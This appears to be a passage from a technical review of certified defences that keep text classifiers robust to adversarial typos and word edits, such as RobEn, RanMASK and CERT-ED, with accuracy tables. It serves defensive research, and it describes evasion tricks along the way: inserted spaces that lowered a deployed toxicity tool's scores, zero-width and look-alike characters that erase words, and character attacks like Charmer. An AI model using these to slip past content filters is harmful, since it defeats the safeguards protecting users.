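The tests covered six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection for measuring language understanding. In SST-2, the system judges whether a film review is positive. In MRPC and QQP, it judges whether two texts mean the same, in MNLI and RTE whether one sentence implies another, and in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question. For comparison, Jones and colleagues attacked each system with a beam search, which changes one word at a time and keeps the five most harmful versions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

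| System | Clean | Under attack | Under every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | too many strings to check |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | too many strings to check |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | too many strings to check |
| RobEn, simpler clusters | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| RobEn, agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

RobEn's 71.3% accuracy is verified, but the corrector's 35.3% is only an upper limit because the attack tried a tiny fraction of the allowed strings. RobEn's advantage on these typos is therefore at least 36 points.

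It lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points compared with ordinary BERT, and the loss varies by task. On SST-2, clean accuracy falls from 93.8% to 83.1%, and verified accuracy is 80.7%. On RTE, verified accuracy is 49.8%, no better than always giving the same answer, which would be right about half the time and perfectly robust. The average verified accuracy of 71.3% therefore includes a task where the certificate has little value.

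On each dataset, an attacker could bring accuracy down to the verified figure by changing at most four words. A certificate limited to four typos per sentence would therefore not have certified any more texts.

RobEn does better when typos can only reorder a word's inner letters. The encoder can use the first letter, the inner letters in alphabetical order and the last letter as the code, so "form" and "from" share a code. Reordering the inner letters never changes this code, even for unknown words. All reordered versions of a sentence therefore have the same code sequence, and verified accuracy equals clean accuracy, at 81.4%. An attack with such reorderings reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

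### Why a typo corrector has no such proof

The corrector in the table comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). It is a recurrent network that reads a possibly misspelled sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears between them, ignoring order. In an example from the paper's code, *Combating Adversarial Misspellings*, it turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed".

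The recognizer has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it predicts "unknown", the system can keep the word as typed, pass it to a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with the neutral word "a". Pruthi and colleagues tested these options with BERT on film reviews. The attacker could make one or two edits per sentence, using the same four kinds of change to inner letters, except that a replacement letter had to be next to the original on the keyboard. The attacker could not edit common function words or words of fewer than four letters. Without a defence, one edit lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%.

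| If the recognizer predicts "unknown" | Words predicted wrongly (%) | Different outputs per 100 typos | Accuracy, one edit (%) | Accuracy, two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the word as typed | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Ask the second recognizer | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Substitute "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The recognizer that substituted "a" made more mistakes than the most accurate one but was more robust, because it gave the attacker fewer different outputs to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues call this number of outputs sensitivity, and RobEn's stability measure applies much the same idea to codes.

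For single edits, they tried every allowed change, so the 75.0% is exact for that small set. For two edits, they kept the most harmful first edit and then searched for a second, which can miss the worst pair. For larger sets, a program can't save work by listing each word's outputs separately and multiplying the counts, because the corrector uses the whole sentence to predict each word, so a typo in one word can change the prediction for another.

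### Changes outside the typo family

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both defences on SST-2 with Charmer. This attack finds the 20 positions where a test character does the most harm, tries every available character there, keeps the most harmful edit and repeats, for up to ten edits. The paper started with five restrictions on the attack, based on the two earlier papers, then lifted them one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified reviews whose predicted label the attack changed.

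| Restriction lifted | Corrector | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| No changes to words shorter than four characters | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| Only one edit per word | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Last character stays the same | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| First character stays the same | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Only lowercase English letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| All five | 100.00 | 100.00 |

RobEn's certificates remain valid despite these failures, because the harmful strings lie outside the certified set, but those strings are easy to type. With the letter restriction lifted, Charmer could use any character in the dataset, including spaces and punctuation, and fewer than 2% of all reviews kept a correct label under RobEn.

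An added space splits a word into two fragments, and each gets its own code. In one review, RobEn turned "asto nding" into "also nothing", while the corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running". *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which extra spaces and full stops lowered the toxicity scores of a deployed system, Google's Perspective tool.

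In principle, the enumeration could include a single added or deleted space. "My aunt was great" has ten places inside words where a space could be added and three spaces that could be deleted, so the program would have to encode thirteen more word sequences, each with its own typos. The proof would still be valid, but codes like "also nothing" suggest that many texts would lose their certificate.

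Charmer's test used only characters that occur in the dataset, so it doesn't cover invisible characters or deliberate look-alikes. RobEn allows only typos made of English letters, so "hate" with a Cyrillic а is not a typo of any vocabulary word and would become the mask token. A zero-width space inside the word would have the same effect, unless an earlier step removes it or splits the word there. An attacker can therefore erase any word with one such character. In *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), an attack that used such characters against fact-checking systems often altered names and main verbs, which matter most to a claim.

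Adding the mask token to every word's list of codes would cover these changes, but it would let the attacker mask the whole sentence. All sentences with the same number of words could then become the same input, so the classifier could certify only one label for each length. Allowing at most one masked word is more practical, and "my aunt was great" would then need 16 runs instead of 4.

The encoder could also remove invisible characters and look words up by their Unicode skeletons. It would still output ordinary English words, so the model would never receive the odd spellings that make skeletons poor input. Neither extension appears in the work of Jones and colleagues.

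The corrector's input can represent only 66 different characters. Pruthi and colleagues don't describe what happens to any others, so the outcome depends on the implementation.

### Later work

Searches found no successor from 2025 or 2026 that also certifies by enumerating codes. Recent work measures resistance to typos instead. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) builds token vectors from the bytes that spell each token, so a misspelling stays close to the intended word. Over 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, the model's next-token probabilities shifted 7.6% less than those of a comparable BPE model, but the test covered only one training run. *RETVec* (2023), an earlier method for turning words into typo-resistant vectors, was least resistant to deleted characters. Neither result bounds the effect of the worst typo.

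Large language models can also recover many misspelled words without a separate corrector. Moffett and Dhingra, in *Close or Cloze?*, built a dataset from nine attack methods to distinguish this ability from guessing words from context. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* found that larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones when up to 16 tokens contained typos.

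RobEn works with any classifier, so an engineer could put the same encoder in front of a newer model and repeat the enumeration. A stronger model might use context to recover some of the distinctions that the codes remove, but if two sentences with different correct labels have the same codes, every model will get at least one of them wrong.

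## Statistical certificates from random deletion and masking

RobEn maps most misspellings of a word to the same input as the word itself. Randomized smoothing uses a weaker form of this idea that works with any classifier. It randomly damages the text before classification, so a text and an altered version of it often produce the same damaged copy.

Suppose a program makes many copies of "my aunt was great" and "my ant was great", and deletes each word of each copy with probability 0.9. In 90% of the copies, the word that differs is deleted, so what remains doesn't depend on which text the copy came from. The classifier's votes on these copies are therefore distributed the same way for both texts, and the majority vote can change only if the other 10% of copies are enough to change it.

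A certificate based on this idea takes four steps:

1. The program makes a batch of damaged copies, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and takes the most frequent label as the prediction.
2. It makes a second, larger batch and counts the votes for that label.
3. From this count, it computes a lower confidence limit *μ* on the label's true vote share, which is the share over infinitely many copies.
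4. A formula converts *μ* into a certified radius.

If the program deletes or masks parts of the raw string, the tokenizer runs afterwards on each damaged copy. The proof treats the tokenizer and network together as a black box that maps a string to a label. A typo may split a word into four tokens or move every later token boundary, but the proof assumes the worst about any copy that contains the typo. The certificate therefore needs no theorem about tokenization and holds even for tokenizers without a finite amplification constant. If the program instead deleted token IDs after tokenization, the radius would be in token edits, and converting it to string edits would require that constant.

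### How deletion covers every kind of edit

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such certificate for edit distance. It deletes each unit of a sequence (a byte, character or word) independently with probability *p*. Random deletion alone is enough to certify against insertions and substitutions as well as deletions.

Suppose the classifier labels 95% of the copies of "my aunt was great" as "positive" and *p* is 0.9. The table shows how much a single word edit could lower this share.

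| Edit | Result | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "aunt" with "ant" | my ant was great | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Insert "very" | my aunt was very great | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Delete "aunt" | my was great | (0.95 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.944 |

For the replacement, copies that contain "aunt" supply at most 10 of the 95 percentage points, so at least 85 come from copies that the altered text produces equally often. For the insertion, 90% of the new copies lack "very", and the classifier labels these "positive" as often as it does the original copies. For the deletion, every copy of the shorter text is also a copy of the original that lacks "aunt". Such copies make up 90% of the original's copies, and the classifier labels at least 85 of those 90 percentage points "positive".

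For texts that differ in several places, the proof uses a longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions alone can produce from both texts. Here it is "my was great". Any copy made only of units from this sequence can come from either text. If the copy keeps *k* units of an *n*-unit text, each way of producing it has probability *p*ⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probabilities for the two texts therefore differ only by a factor that depends on the difference in length. The proof counts the votes of these shared copies and assumes that every other copy of the altered text votes for a different label.

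Among all combinations of *r* edits, *r* replacements give the lowest bound. They leave the label with a share of at least *μ* − 1 + *pʳ*. If the label needs a share *ν* to win, which is 0.5 for an ordinary majority, the certified radius is

⌊log(1 + *ν* − *μ*) / log *p*⌋.

With *ν* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.95, a deletion rate of 0.90 gives a radius of 5, and a rate of 0.99 gives 59. The formula depends on the classifier only through its vote share. Huang and colleagues call their bound loose, because the usual method for finding the exact worst case was intractable for edit distance.

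The radius is larger if the attacker has fewer options. With the same vote share and a deletion rate of 0.90, the bounds in the table give a radius of 6 edits if the attacker can only insert and 21 if the attacker can only delete.

### Malware files and short sentences

The deletion rate also caps the radius. Even if every copy votes for the same label, *μ* is at most 1, so *pʳ* can't fall below 0.5. The radius is therefore at most 6 at a deletion rate of 90% and 68 at 99%.

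Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes and labels it benign or malicious. The table gives results on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The last column follows from the formula.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy (%) | Median radius (bytes) | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9 | none | none |
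| 90% | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

The median radii are close to the maximum possible, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous. Verified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Trying every file within that radius would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the network, while the statistical method needs a few thousand.

An attacker has little reason to make a harmless program look malicious, so the two labels don't need equal protection. Huang and colleagues therefore lowered the vote share needed for "malicious". This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%, without lowering accuracy. Results were weaker on a second collection, VTFeed, where a 99% deletion rate reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

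Program files are so long that they can lose nearly all their bytes and still have enough left to classify. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file of 250,000 bytes keeps about 1,250. At the same rate, "I hate this so much!" would lose every character in about 90% of copies. The classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label would win the vote regardless of the sentence's content.

This problem affects texts no longer than the maximum radius. If *pⁿ* is above 0.5, more than half the copies of a text with *n* units are empty. With word deletion at 90%, every text of up to six words therefore gets the same label, and at 99% so does every text of up to 68 words, which makes their certificates valid but useless.

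### Replacements from a list

Several methods apply random changes to whole words, and they differ in what an attacker may substitute for a word. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows only listed synonyms, as Jia and colleagues did, but the attacker may replace every word at once.

SAFER replaces each word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, instead of deleting words. The certificate depends on how much these sets overlap. If the sets for "good" and its synonym "fine" each have 100 words and share 90 of them, a random replacement for "good" would be an equally likely replacement for "fine" 90% of the time.

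To certify a text, the program finds the smallest overlap for each word and multiplies these overlaps. If two words have smallest overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8 and the rest have no synonyms, the product is 0.72. The attacker can then lower the winning label's share by at most 0.28 and raise another label's by at most 0.28, so a lead of more than 0.56 guarantees that the prediction won't change.

The overlap is often complete. Ye and colleagues build the sets from chains of synonyms, and if a chain connects no more than 100 words, they all get the same set. Exchanging one for another then doesn't affect the vote at all. As with RobEn's codes, larger groups make the prediction more stable but remove more information:

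| Maximum set size | Accuracy on IMDB (%) | Verified accuracy on IMDB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

These figures are for a CNN. With the same synonym lists, Jia and colleagues' interval method reached 79.74%. SAFER can also use BERT, which raised verified accuracy on IMDB to 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER's verified accuracy was 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the interval method.

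SAFER's certificate does not cover the typo "haet" because it is on no synonym list. Ye and colleagues suggest adding an unknown-word symbol to every list as a simple remedy and leave better ones to future work.

### Any word in place of another

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which replaces randomly chosen words with a mask symbol. The symbol is the same whichever word it hides, so the defender doesn't need to know which synonyms the attacker will use. The certificate covers every misspelling, look-alike letter or invisible character inside a word, provided the number of words stays the same.

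At a masking rate of 80%, each copy of the five-word sentence "I hate this so much!" shows one word. If a writer types "haet", four copies out of five hide the typo. If the writer instead deletes a space and gets "Ihate this so much!", every copy has four positions instead of five. None of these copies can match a copy of the original sentence, so the certificate doesn't cover this typo at any radius.

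A certificate that allows any word replacement also covers replacements that should change the label. In Huang and colleagues' example, "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word for the first sentence must give all three the same label, so at least one label is wrong. SAFER's lists are meant to prevent this. For methods without lists, a large radius is desirable only when changing a few words would not change the correct label, as in a long news article.

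Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half the texts in AG News against any change of five words, and more than half of those in SST-2 against any change of two. *MaskPure* (2024), a later masking method, reports RanMASK's results on AG News at different masking rates. As the rate rises from 40% to 90%, accuracy falls from 96.2% to 91.1% and the median radius rises from one word to five.

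These radii depend on an approximation. RanMASK's formula limits the loss of votes to *β* times the chance that a copy leaves a changed word visible. *β* is the winning label's share of votes among copies of the original text that leave at least one of the same word positions visible. According to *MaskPure*, both methods replace *β* with an estimate of the label's overall vote share. The true *β* could be higher, so the resulting radius isn't fully proven. Setting *β* to 1 is always safe but can give a smaller radius.

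*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents, where an attacker changes words to move a document up the list.

### Inserted and deleted words

CERT-ED applies RS-Del's deletion to words and extends the proof to more than two labels. Its program splits the text at spaces, deletes words at random, rejoins the rest with spaces and passes the string to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with its own subword tokenizer.

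The extension uses an upper limit *μ′* on the vote share of the second most frequent label. If *r* edits can lower the winner's share by 1 − *pʳ* and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, the radius is

⌊log(1 − (*μ* − *μ′*)/2) / log *p*⌋.

This is the same as the earlier formula when there are two labels, but it can give a larger radius when there are more, because the losing votes may be spread over several labels. For example, with *μ* = 0.7, *μ′* = 0.1 and a deletion rate of 0.9, the radius is 3, while a formula that compares only *μ* with 0.5 gives 2.

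Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five datasets. SpamAssassin contains legitimate and spam emails, while LUN and SatNews test the detection of unreliable and satirical news. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the median radius in words. Both methods used a deletion or masking rate of 90%.

| Dataset | Average words | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
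| AG News | 38 | 94.84 | 92.43; 4 | 91.72; 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47 | 86.87; 2 | 88.26; 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02 | 97.65; 6 | 97.81; 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16 | 97.91; 6 | 98.28; 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22 | 92.09; 4 | 93.18; 5 |

RanMASK's guarantee covers only replacements, so it is weaker than CERT-ED's at the same radius. On the four datasets with long texts, CERT-ED provides this stronger guarantee without losing accuracy. RanMASK does better on AG News, probably because masks preserve the positions of the remaining words, which helps when there are few of them.

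The next table shows how the deletion rate affects CERT-ED, again as accuracy and median radius.

| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 93.33; 2 | 89.60; 1 | 97.81; 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.72; 3 | 88.26; 2 | 97.81; 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.75; 3 | 85.58; 3 | 97.81; 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.05; 0 | 68.02; 6 | 84.19; 25 |

At a 99% deletion rate, accuracy on AG News falls to the level of guessing among four topics, because a 38-word text loses all its words 68% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how much of the text indicates the label. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails have about the same average length, but a review's label can depend on one adjective, while a spam email usually contains many signs of spam.

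### From word edits to character edits

When a program splits text at spaces, one character edit causes at most two word edits, so CERT-ED's radius covers half as many arbitrary character edits, rounded down. At a rate of 90%, the median radius is therefore one character edit on AG News and IMDB, two on SatNews, and three on SpamAssassin and LUN. The full radius applies if no edit adds, removes or replaces a space.

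At a deletion rate of 80%, the median radius on AG News is two words. At least half the texts therefore have a certificate against any single character edit, including a change to a space or a switch to a Cyrillic letter. LipsLev, the deterministic alternative, verified 38.80% of AG News texts against a single character edit, with a less accurate network. But LipsLev runs the network only once per text, and its certificates have no sampling error.

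RobEn's certificates allow a typo in every word, but only in the inner letters, while CERT-ED's allow any changes, but only in a few words. So neither covers a long email with a typo in the first letter of every word.

Huang and colleagues note that the proof still holds if the tokenizer treats every character as a unit, and the radius would then count character edits. But word fragments give a classifier much less information than whole words do, and at a deletion rate of 90%, "I hate this so much!" would keep only two characters on average. The paper's experiments on text delete only whole words.

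Huang and colleagues also tested the classifiers against five published attacks. Apart from sampling errors, an attack can only change a certified prediction by going beyond the certified radius. One attack, DeepWordBug, makes typos in the words that matter most to the prediction. On AG News, accuracy under this attack was 43.5% for ordinary RoBERTa, 47.7% for RanMASK and 56.9% for CERT-ED. On SpamAssassin, the corresponding accuracies were 80.2%, 92.1% and 94.3%.

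CERT-ED did worse than RanMASK against some attacks that insert words, although only CERT-ED has a certificate for insertions. Under the Clare attack, CERT-ED's accuracy on AG News was 67.9%, compared with 77.3% for RanMASK. But each attack had ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED runs faster, so Clare could test more variants against it, making an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. The comparison therefore can't show which classifier is more robust to insertions.

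### Noise after the tokenizer

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023; not the group behind A3T and ARC) certifies four word-level operations: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It adds noise to the sequence of word vectors instead of to the string. For example, it uses Gaussian noise for insertions, sets vectors to zero at random for deletions, and shuffles the word order. On AG News, Amazon and IMDB, its average certified accuracy was 81.7% across five kinds of attack.

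It excludes typos on the grounds that a spell checker can easily correct them. This is doubtful, since a restricted typo attack reversed 70% of the correct predictions of Pruthi and colleagues' typo corrector. Because the noise comes after tokenization, a guarantee for raw strings would again need a proof about the tokenizer.

Text-CRS measures reordering by the total distance the words move. Deleting the first of *n* words moves each of the remaining *n* − 1 words one place forward and moves the empty place *n* − 1 positions to the end. The total is 2(*n* − 1), or 98 for a text of 50 words. Huang and colleagues show that the certified total can't exceed *n*, even if all copies vote the same way. They conclude that Text-CRS, as a certificate for edit distance, has a radius of zero for any text longer than two words.

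This conclusion applies to the worst case. Deleting a word near the end moves few others, so a Text-CRS certificate may cover it. The calculation also assumes that the text fills every position in the network's input, but Text-CRS pads shorter texts to a fixed length, and a short text with a lot of padding may stay within the limit wherever the deletion occurs. The reported accuracy therefore has some meaning, but it can't be compared with CERT-ED's because it doesn't measure how many arbitrary word edits the certificates cover.

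### A deletion rate for each length

Since long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, a single rate is a compromise. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, set the rate for a text of *n* words to

max(*p*₀, 1 − *k*/*n*),

where *p*₀ is a minimum rate and *k* is roughly the number of words that a text of average length keeps at that rate. For IMDB with *p*₀ = 0.9, *k* is 23. A review of 100 words then has a rate of 90% and keeps ten words on average, while a review of 460 words has a rate of 95% and keeps 23. The higher rate raises the longer review's ceiling from 6 word edits to 13.

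The proof becomes harder because inserting a word changes the deletion rate for the entire text. When two texts can produce the same copy, the ratio of its probabilities now depends on how many words it keeps, rather than being the same for every copy. AdaptDel assumes that the votes for the winning label come from the copies whose probability falls most, and adds up the probabilities of these copies until they reach the observed vote share. Because the rate depends only on length, the program can check each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions without listing the altered texts.

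A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of text lengths. The table gives accuracy in percent and the mean radius in words. The percentages in the headings are deletion rates, which are minimums for AdaptDel. Yelp contains reviews with one to five stars.

| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, 90% | AdaptDel, 95% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.57; 0.75 | 56.98; 0.99 | 48.40; 1.41 | 56.22; 0.77 |
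| IMDB | 88.26; 2.35 | 87.99; 2.86 | 85.25; 4.26 | 88.06; 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.81; 5.03 | 97.73; 6.25 | 97.69; 11.58 | 96.93; 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.20; 4.94 | 97.88; 5.65 | 96.19; 9.64 | 95.09; 10.69 |

With the same minimum deletion rate as CERT-ED, AdaptDel raises the mean radius by 14% to 32% and lowers accuracy by no more than 1.6 points. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, but much of this gain probably comes from deleting more words. AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% achieves most of that increase, with higher accuracy on both datasets.

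Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of a few hundred words and a vocabulary of 50,265, each additional edit multiplies this number by several million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to about five more word edits.

### Prompts for language models

Two methods for language-model prompts offer guarantees of a different kind. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on a prompt and on versions with some tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. Its guarantee covers a limited number of added tokens, so it applies to a raw string only if the added text doesn't change the original prompt's tokens. SmoothLLM takes a vote over copies of the prompt with randomly changed characters, but its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters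 change.

### Samples, errors and abstentions

Smoothing requires running the classifier on many altered copies of each text. CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 more for the certificate. The second batch has to be separate because the label may have won the first vote partly by luck. On one A100 graphics processor, CERT-ED took 2.4 seconds per text on AG News and 5.8 seconds on SatNews. RanMASK took longer, at 4.0 and 17.8 seconds, because its masked copies are as long as the original text, while CERT-ED's copies are much shorter.

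More copies give a tighter confidence limit, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose 96% of the copies vote for the winning label, the deletion rate is 99% and the confidence level is 95%. With 100 copies, the lower limit on the true share is about 0.911 and the radius is 52. With 4,000 copies, the limit is about 0.954 and the radius is 60. If the true share were known to be exactly 0.96, the radius would be 61.

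At 95% confidence, about 50 of 1,000 certificates could lack a valid basis, although many of these predictions may still be robust. SAFER uses 5,000 copies and allows an error of 1%. A stricter level can reduce the radius only slightly. In the example with 4,000 copies, lowering the error to 0.1% reduces the radius from 60 to 59.

If the vote is close, the lower confidence limit may fall below the share needed to win. For example, if 2,040 of 4,000 copies receive the leading label, the limit is about 0.497. RS-Del then abstains, so a deployed system needs another way to handle the text, such as human review. CERT-ED still predicts a label if its two batches disagree, but reports a radius of zero.

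The certificate applies to the vote over infinitely many copies, but a deployed system counts a finite number. An altered text at the edge of the radius might have a true share of only 0.502 for the certified label. A vote over 1,000 copies would then choose a different label about 45% of the time, even though the certificate is correct. Requiring a share of 0.55 instead of 0.5 in the radius formula reduces this chance to below one in a thousand for every text within the radius. With *μ* = 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.90, it also lowers the radius from 5 to 4.
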